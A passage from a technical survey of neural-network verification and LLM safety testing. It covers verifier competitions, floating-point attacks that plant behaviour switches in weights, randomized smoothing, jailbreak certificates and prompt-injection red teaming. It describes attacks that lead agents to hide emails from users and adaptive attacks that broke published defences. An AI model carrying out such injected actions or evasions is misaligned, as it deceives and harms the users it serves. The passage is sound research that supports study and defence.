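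| Tool | Score 2025 | Wrong answers 2025, exact check | Wrong answers 2025, small tolerance | Score 2026 | Tasks settled 2026 | Wrong answers 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 2 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 17 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 19 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
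| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 20 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 0 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 437 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it settled 94% of the regular tasks in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Branch and bound therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples, though it may not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

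The competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and some designers shrink or simplify their networks to make them suitable. The 94% therefore does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a network that someone wants to deploy. Kaulen contributed a harder benchmark in 2026, built from six image classifiers that developers had trained to make robustness provable. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 queries about these networks, and on 14% of the queries about one of them.

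Training for provable robustness also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one of the six networks labelled 57% of the test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 35% that the network would still give the correct label if each pixel value changed by up to 8/255.

The number of wrong answers in 2025 depended heavily on rounding. The organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored everything twice, once checking each counterexample exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, because each newly accepted counterexample could contradict another tool's proof. In 2026, a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance still earned points but could no longer count against a proof.

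SobolBox gave most of the wrong answers in 2025. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. A 2026 tool called Agate gave 955 wrong answers, mainly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, although its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool. This result is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the verifier is sound on every network. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output proofs that others can check. How a verifier was written would then matter much less, because users would have to trust only the checker.

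### How large the verified networks are

Both reports give the same range of network sizes for these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
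| TLL Verify Bench | Artificial test functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| cGAN | Generate road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify images | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

The number of weights alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The largest networks in TLL Verify Bench have 67 million weights, but many of these are zero and each network has only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small squares. VGGNet16, an image classifier, has about 150,000 inputs. Its queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. Single-pixel queries leave nearly all the inputs fixed, so proving one establishes little about the network's general behaviour.

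The vision transformers are closest in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The transformers label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The language model Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights as VGGNet16 and about 37 million times as many as the larger of these transformers.

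### Rounding errors between the proof and the deployed network

Most verifiers prove properties of an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

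In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) turned this difference into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to be exact. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the image in the surrounding region that came closest to changing the label, and applied tiny random changes to it until rounding errors made the network label it differently. MIPVerify had certified that no image in that region would get a different label. The random changes had to suit the software, because the five ways of computing a layer that they examined all rounded differently.

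Szász and colleagues point out that even a verifier with exact arithmetic proves a property of the idealised network, not the one that runs. Their main concern is the order of operations. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2^53. If it computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 instead, the result is 1. An interval verifier that used the second order would report a range from 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that a machine using the first order would produce.

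Floating-point precision has a similar effect. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An attacker who supplies the weights can build such a sum into the network and use its result as a switch. The network then behaves well on the verifier's machine but misclassifies most inputs on the victim's, without needing a special input as a trigger. Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly.

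To cover the deployed network, the specification has to include the number format and every order in which the hardware might add the numbers, which may vary from one run to the next on parallel chips. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes verification much harder, and they knew of no verifier that was sound under those conditions. One alternative is to run the network in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding is easier to control. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits.

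### Certifiers that account for rounding

Some certifiers include rounding errors in the proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) starts from a simple robustness test based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. The margin m is the winning label's score minus another label's score. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance and m > Lε, then no input within distance ε can put the other label ahead. For example, if m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 1.5, so the winning label stays ahead. The certifier computes a valid L from the weights once, and each check then takes milliseconds.

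The test is simple enough that Tobler and colleagues could write a certifier for it and formally verify the certifier. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no rounding errors. But its proof assumes that the network also computes with real numbers, without rounding, and Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried.

In these counterexamples, the input changed by at most about two millionths in single precision, and by between 0.0004 and 0.009 in half precision, which has fewer digits. When Murray searched for pairs of ordinary images at the distances people normally certify, he found no false certificates for the three original networks. The rounding gap therefore looks like a minor problem for an honestly trained network in single precision, although his search could have missed some cases.

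Rounding error becomes serious if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so the addition destroys fine detail that the output layer cannot restore. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to a classifier of CIFAR-10 images led to at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

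Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the idealised network and adds a limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. The margin then has to exceed the two effects combined. His certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. It certified nearly as many images as before on every network except the CIFAR-10 one, where measuring the network before deployment recovered most of the lost certifications.

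The proof checker Rocq checked the proof of the method, but the certifier that Murray ran is a separate Python program without a proof. The method also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation to the nearest number in the standard way. As with seL4, users still have to trust the parts that the formal proof doesn't cover, which here include the running code. PyRAT's developers also say that their verifier handles floating point soundly on ordinary processors.

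### Why transformers are harder

The same methods work less well on transformers. Their central operation, self-attention, scores how relevant each earlier token is by multiplying together numbers that each depend on the input. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies the products and the softmax as the main additional difficulties. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the same range for x times x, although a square is never negative. Linear bounds on products are also loose, and every layer of a language model computes many products.

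Text also makes it harder to choose the input region. A small change to a pixel gives a similar image, but tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by a small amount. If the region is all texts up to n tokens, a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one, which is infeasible even for fairly short texts, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes. Verifiers need either a region with some structure, such as all texts that match a pattern, or an argument based on the weights.

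The safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem by verifying a small classifier network that takes its input from a language model. In one of its two data sets, the task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers took sentences that ask this, generated rewordings and used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers. They drew a box around the numbers for each sentence and its rewordings. The verifier has to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as this kind of question.

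This proof covers a classifier with about 4,000 weights and leaves the language model in the trusted computing base (TCB). A new rewording could produce numbers outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

Lipschitz certification can be applied to much larger networks. Murray mentions recent work that used it on models with billions of weights. However, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that forcing a transformer to have a small Lipschitz constant weakens the selective attention that makes it capable, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the lost capability. Certificates from random sampling also work on large networks, but they have some probability of being wrong.

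### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

A general-purpose verifier treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers know how a network solves its task, they may be able to write a much shorter proof. In 2024, Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

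Running the network on every list proves its exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and every extra position multiplies the number of runs by 64. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it, the proof needs to bound how much more strongly the network attends to a larger number than to a smaller one, and how reliably the copying works. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers to compare.

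A shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound because it replaces exact calculations with worst-case estimates. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies by length and by the accuracy they could guarantee, and found that a more faithful account of the mechanism led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looked like noise. Each piece of it has little effect, but without an explanation of the noise, the bound has to cover the case where all the pieces combine in the worst possible way.

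Later work applies similar ideas to real language models, though only to parts of what they do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding about a transformer's internals, such as which token receives the most attention for one input, holds for every point in a small region around that input. It works with models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights.

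One of its techniques uses the normalisation step in each layer, which rescales a list of d numbers so that their mean is zero and their squares add up to d. No number in the list can then exceed √(d − 1) in size. This limit holds however loose the bounds from earlier layers are, so the bounds cannot keep growing with depth. But the limit is itself loose. In the smallest GPT-2, where d = 768, it is about 27.7, while the typical size of the numbers is 1. Much more work would also be needed to get from a result about attention to one about the text that the model writes.

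*BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a transformer with simpler extracted versions and bounds the difference between the two. If every block had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that it could not magnify an error in its input, the total error would be at most the sum of the errors in the individual blocks. If the constant were 2, 20 further blocks could magnify an early error about a million times. *BlockCert* certifies local Lipschitz constants for some parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, but measures the block errors on sample prompts and assumes values for the remaining constants. It therefore does not claim a formal guarantee for all the inputs of a real language model.

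## Certificates from random sampling

To certify a claim by random sampling, people run a network many times on randomly altered or randomly drawn inputs, count the answers, and apply statistics. This requires only the network's answers, not its weights, so people can use it on networks far too large for the verifiers in the annual competition.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into a new classifier whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large those changes can be.

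To label an image x, g makes many noisy copies of it. In each copy, it adds Gaussian noise, which means a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. It runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. To certify that label, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common label, A.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
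3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the label A. The method allows a small probability α, such as 0.1%, that this bound is too high.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify that g returns A for every image within distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p) of x. Otherwise, abstain.

Here, Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve's area below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 could mean changing one pixel value from 0 to 1, or changing 1,000 of them by about 8/255 each.

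If all n copies get the label A, then p = α^(1/n), because n agreements in a row would have a probability below α if the true probability were any lower. The table shows the results for σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies, all labelled A | Lower bound p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

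### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

An attacker who changes x by δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ. The old and new distributions overlap, so f's outputs on one limit its possible outputs on the other, whatever f is.

In the worst case, f returns A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and another label on the other side. If 99.31% of the original cloud is on the A side, the boundary is 2.46σ away from x. The attacker has to shift the cloud that far before half of it crosses the boundary and A loses its majority. With σ = 0.5, the distance is 1.23, as in the table.

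Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same p does worse than this one, so the certificate doesn't depend on f's weights or design. They also proved that the radius R can't be improved without more information about f, because for any change longer than R, there is a classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed version would switch labels.

Each sample is one ordinary run of the network, so a larger network makes certification slower only because each run takes longer. Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier with about 25 million weights on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certifying each photograph took 110 seconds and used 100,000 noisy copies of it. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the photographs correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5.

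A larger radius requires more samples or more noise. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 2 takes at least 218,000 samples. A radius of 2.5 takes about 24 million, which would require more than seven hours per photograph at the same speed. But more noise hides more of the picture. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier was right on only 44% of the photographs, and on only 12% was it both right and certified to a radius of 3.

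### Limits of the radius

The certificate covers only g, so an operator who deploys f alone gets no guarantee. Deploying g requires running f many times for every answer, and usually training f on noisy images, because an ordinary network often mislabels them. With 100 copies, g answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make g abstain more often by choosing a change within the certified radius that leaves A with only slightly more than half of the votes.

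The radius is also small compared with the noise. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has d = 150,528 pixel values, and Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.5, that length is 194, about 100 times the radius of 1.91 in the table. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) puts the best practical radius at around 4σ, however many pixels there are. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.91 evenly over the photograph, each pixel value changes by only about 1.25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

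Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied distances that raise each change to a power p above 2, which gives more weight to the largest changes. For a broad class of noise that treats every pixel value independently, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of pixel values. When p is high, an image with 100 times as many pixels gets at most about a tenth of the radius.

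There are two partial answers. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can grow with the resolution. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that certifiers can prove a larger radius if they also use information about how the probabilities change near x.

Attackers may not keep their changes within this distance. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on a road sign can change the pixels by far more than R. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends such certificates as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. That seems right, since a classifier that fails under invisible changes is unlikely to withstand visible ones. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk, because users may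 expect more than the certificate covers.

### Erasing and changing tokens

Because tokens are discrete, Gaussian noise doesn't work directly on text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes. Researchers instead erase, mask or replace tokens.

Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), needs no randomness. A safety filter checks the prompt and every version of it with up to a fixed number of tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to 20 tokens to the end, one of the versions checked is the original request. The system therefore blocks the prompt if the filter recognises the original as harmful.

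This takes 21 checks if the attacker can only add tokens at the end. It takes 4,526 if the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 30 tokens. Each check can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake, so false alarms increase with the number of erased tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise even without added tokens.

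Random masking is closer to the method for images. Suppose the software masks each token independently with probability 0.1, and a detector judges many masked copies of a harmful request. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the software hides all the changes with probability 0.1^d. In the worst case, the detector misses every copy in which a changed token remains visible. If it flagged a share p of the copies before the attack, it still flags at least p − (1 − 0.1^d) afterward. Even if p is almost 1, the guaranteed share is only about 10% after one replacement and 1% after two.

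A majority vote would therefore certify nothing. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead raise the alarm if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. They used language models as detectors and tested 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each and 99% confidence per request. With random replacement instead of masking, the average certified radius was 1.02 tokens for Vicuna-7B, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 2.02 for GPT-4o. (The numbers in the first two names give the weights in billions.)

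These radii depend heavily on the low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 10% in a smaller comparison, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by looking at harmless prompts, but did not independently estimate how often it would cause false alarms. A server would also have to run the detector tens of thousands of times per prompt to apply the threshold reliably.

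A much larger radius would make little sense for such short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that the requests were sure to stay harmful only up to about 2.1 token changes on average, because a few more can remove the harmful part. But an attacker can reword the entire request and keep its meaning, which puts it far outside the radius. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of what attackers do.

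SmoothLLM, described in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of two known types of attack falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability that the attack fails, estimated from those two types. The resulting certificate is more realistic but still doesn't cover an attacker who designs a prompt to survive the changes.

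### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Another type of certificate leaves the model as it is and covers its behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts. The tester writes a rule for judging answers and a program that draws prompts at random from that distribution. The tester then draws N prompts independently and counts the acceptable answers. The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) turns the count into an interval that contains the true rate of acceptable answers with at least the stated confidence. For example, if 950 out of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% interval runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%.

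*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such distributions. The tester stores related questions or scenarios as a network, and the program turns randomly chosen parts of it into prompts. Under a distribution of adversarial prompts, the 4-billion-weight Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, with 95% confidence. *BEAVER* (2025) combines bounds that are certain for each prompt with a statistical bound over 300 sampled prompts. For each of five models, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky.

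*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies the same statistics to agents that choose tools from a public registry. Over ten rounds, a language model added misleading entries to a pool of 300 tools, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. In 1,000 trials per test, with models of 4 to 14 billion weights, the certified upper bound on the agent's success rate fell to about 20% in the two hardest tests. A trial counted as a failure if the agent chose badly in any of the ten rounds, so success over a whole trial is rarer than a good single choice. If the rounds were independent, an agent that chose well 85% of the time would succeed in only about 20% of trials.

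All these results certify that a model fails often, the case in which such certificates are most useful against attackers. If at least 24% of the prompts in a distribution leak an email address, an attacker who samples prompts from it will succeed at least that often. But a certificate that failures are rare gives no guarantee about a prompt that an attacker chose. It also depends on the rule that judges the answers, which is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) and is often another language model.

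Even for one fixed prompt, a small sample can leave a wide range of possible failure rates. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) gave a dangerous request to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. In one setting, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, so the 95% interval for the failure rate ran from 0 to 5.2%.

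They then used the same budget to search for harmful answers directly. The model provides the probability of each token in an answer, and the product of these is the probability of the answer. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of all harmful answers, however many the search misses. The bound was about 4 in 10 million, so someone who kept repeating the request would need at most about 2.4 million attempts on average to get a harmful answer. The test for harm was crude, though, because any answer that contained one of three listed terms counted as harmful.

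Long conversations weaken a certificate further. If the model is safe with probability at least 99% in each turn, whatever came before, then the probability that it stays safe through 50 turns is at least 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this bound by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the risk within each group and in transitions between groups.

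Such a certificate also no longer holds when the system changes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of models that grade other models' answers. It lists changes that require a new calculation, including changes to the model, its sampling settings and the distribution of prompts. The distribution may include known attacks, but an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt changes it too, and the operator may not notice.

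## Testing by attack and what a clean result proves

Red teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails, as the "tiger teams" of Anderson's day did with operating systems. Testers of language models mostly look for jailbreaks, in which a user gets an answer the developer has forbidden, and for prompt injections. Like random sampling, red teaming needs only the model's answers, so it works on models of any size. Developers publish the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and regulators have begun to rely on them.

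### Red teaming as a measurement

A red-team result depends on a threat model, an attack budget and a scoring rule. The budget is the time, computing power and number of attempts the attackers get. The scoring rule determines which attempts count as successes. The attack success rate is usually the share of attempts that succeed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, and could see the conversation that led up to it. In one scenario, a user asked an agent for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In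 most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer hid this from the user.

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to break 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For Opus 4.5, 0.5% is the success rate of a typical attempt by a mixed crowd, while 35% is the share of scenarios the crowd broke with thousands of attempts.

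### What each kind of attack can miss

The simplest test replays a fixed set of prompts. It is easy to run and repeat, but it contains only known attacks, and developers can train their models to resist them. The result also depends on which models the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5, while the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A test set collected only from the weaker Qwen model would therefore have given Opus 4.5 a clean result, even though other attacks had broken it.

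In an automated search, a program proposes an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. Some programs use the model's weights to calculate which changes would help, some mutate and select promising prompts, and some train a second language model to attack. A program that finds nothing may be too weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier models trained to attack found no successful attacks on the leading models, and so had no successes to learn from.

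Human attackers are inventive but expensive, and their skill varies widely. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while training those models to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that, on a copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in a small share. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

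### What a test with no failures rules out

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees 299 clean trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. More generally, n clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the same confidence.

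The scoring rule affects this bound. If the rule catches only 80% of real failures, 299 clean trials rule out a recorded failure rate above 1%, which corresponds to a true failure rate above 1.25%.

The probability that a model is safe depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test as well as on the result, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change the tester's prior belief. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs and its failure rates are assumptions, but the mathematics is elementary and easy to check.

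Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails at an elevated rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at an acceptable rate, for example p/2. After n clean trials, one multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.1%, a clean result on all of them gives Λ = 0.77. Someone who had given the worse hypothesis a 50% probability would lower it to about 44%. If p is 1%, the same result would lower it from 50% to about 7%.

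Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. Zero failures is the strongest evidence for safety that a test can produce, so testers can calculate this ceiling before they start. The table shows how many clean trials different claims require.

| Elevated failure rate p | To halve the odds | To rule out p at 95% confidence | To cut the odds tenfold |
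|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, even a clean result can't halve the odds when the failure rate p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 72,000 trials. Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging test sets for harms this rare and look for other kinds of evidence.

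Kaur claims that with 520 prompts and p = 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a single failure also favours the better model: the worse model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the better one about 2.6 times. A reproducible failure still proves that the model is capable of that failure, and no number of clean trials can refute this.

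### Why discrimination matters more than attack success

Kaur's formula also works for attacks that adapt to the model. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9. When p is 0.1%, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds by the same factor.

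Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. This campaign succeeds against unsafe models as often as the first one, but it barely distinguishes them from acceptable models.

These rates are illustrative. To measure the first, testers would have to run the same campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because testers would first need to know that a model is acceptable.

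### Attackers who choose their inputs

The formulas assume independent trials, but people often write many test prompts from a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts, too few to rule out a 1% failure rate.

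Attempts are even less independent when attackers learn from each reply. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries, and it succeeded more often when it could use them one after another than when it made independent attempts. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against several models began to come faster, probably because participants had found a strategy they could reuse.

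Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, ten would succeed in about 38% of cases and 100 in about 99%. Presumably some targets were much easier to break than others, so a single failure rate doesn't describe them all.

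Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. This makes the assumption that trials are independent more plausible, but 299 expert campaigns would cost far more than 299 prompts. The result would also apply only to attackers like those in the test.

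Kaur also acknowledges that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another. A clean result therefore gives no guarantee about prompts an attacker chooses, and neither do the certificates from random sampling. The boundary of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ is useful for planning tests of ordinary use, but it doesn't measure security against attack.

### Published defences that adaptive attacks broke

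An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. The developers of those defences had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Tramer and colleagues concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

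Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models in 2025. For each defence, they chose the most promising attack from those based on the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm, or manual work by people. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
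| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

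Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that task. The attackers got around this by presenting the malicious action as a step that the user's request required. Many of the injections that passed the filters looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many genuine office notes.

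MELON runs the model a second time with a different, harmless request and flags an attack if the model takes the same actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the rate rose to 95%, because the injected text could give different instructions for the second run.

These rates don't predict what a casual attacker would achieve, because Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power and, against the filters, their search had access to the filter's confidence in each decision. They warn against ranking the defences by these rates, since the tests differed. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Like Anderson, they hold that a failed attack never proves that a defence is robust.

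### Results on current models

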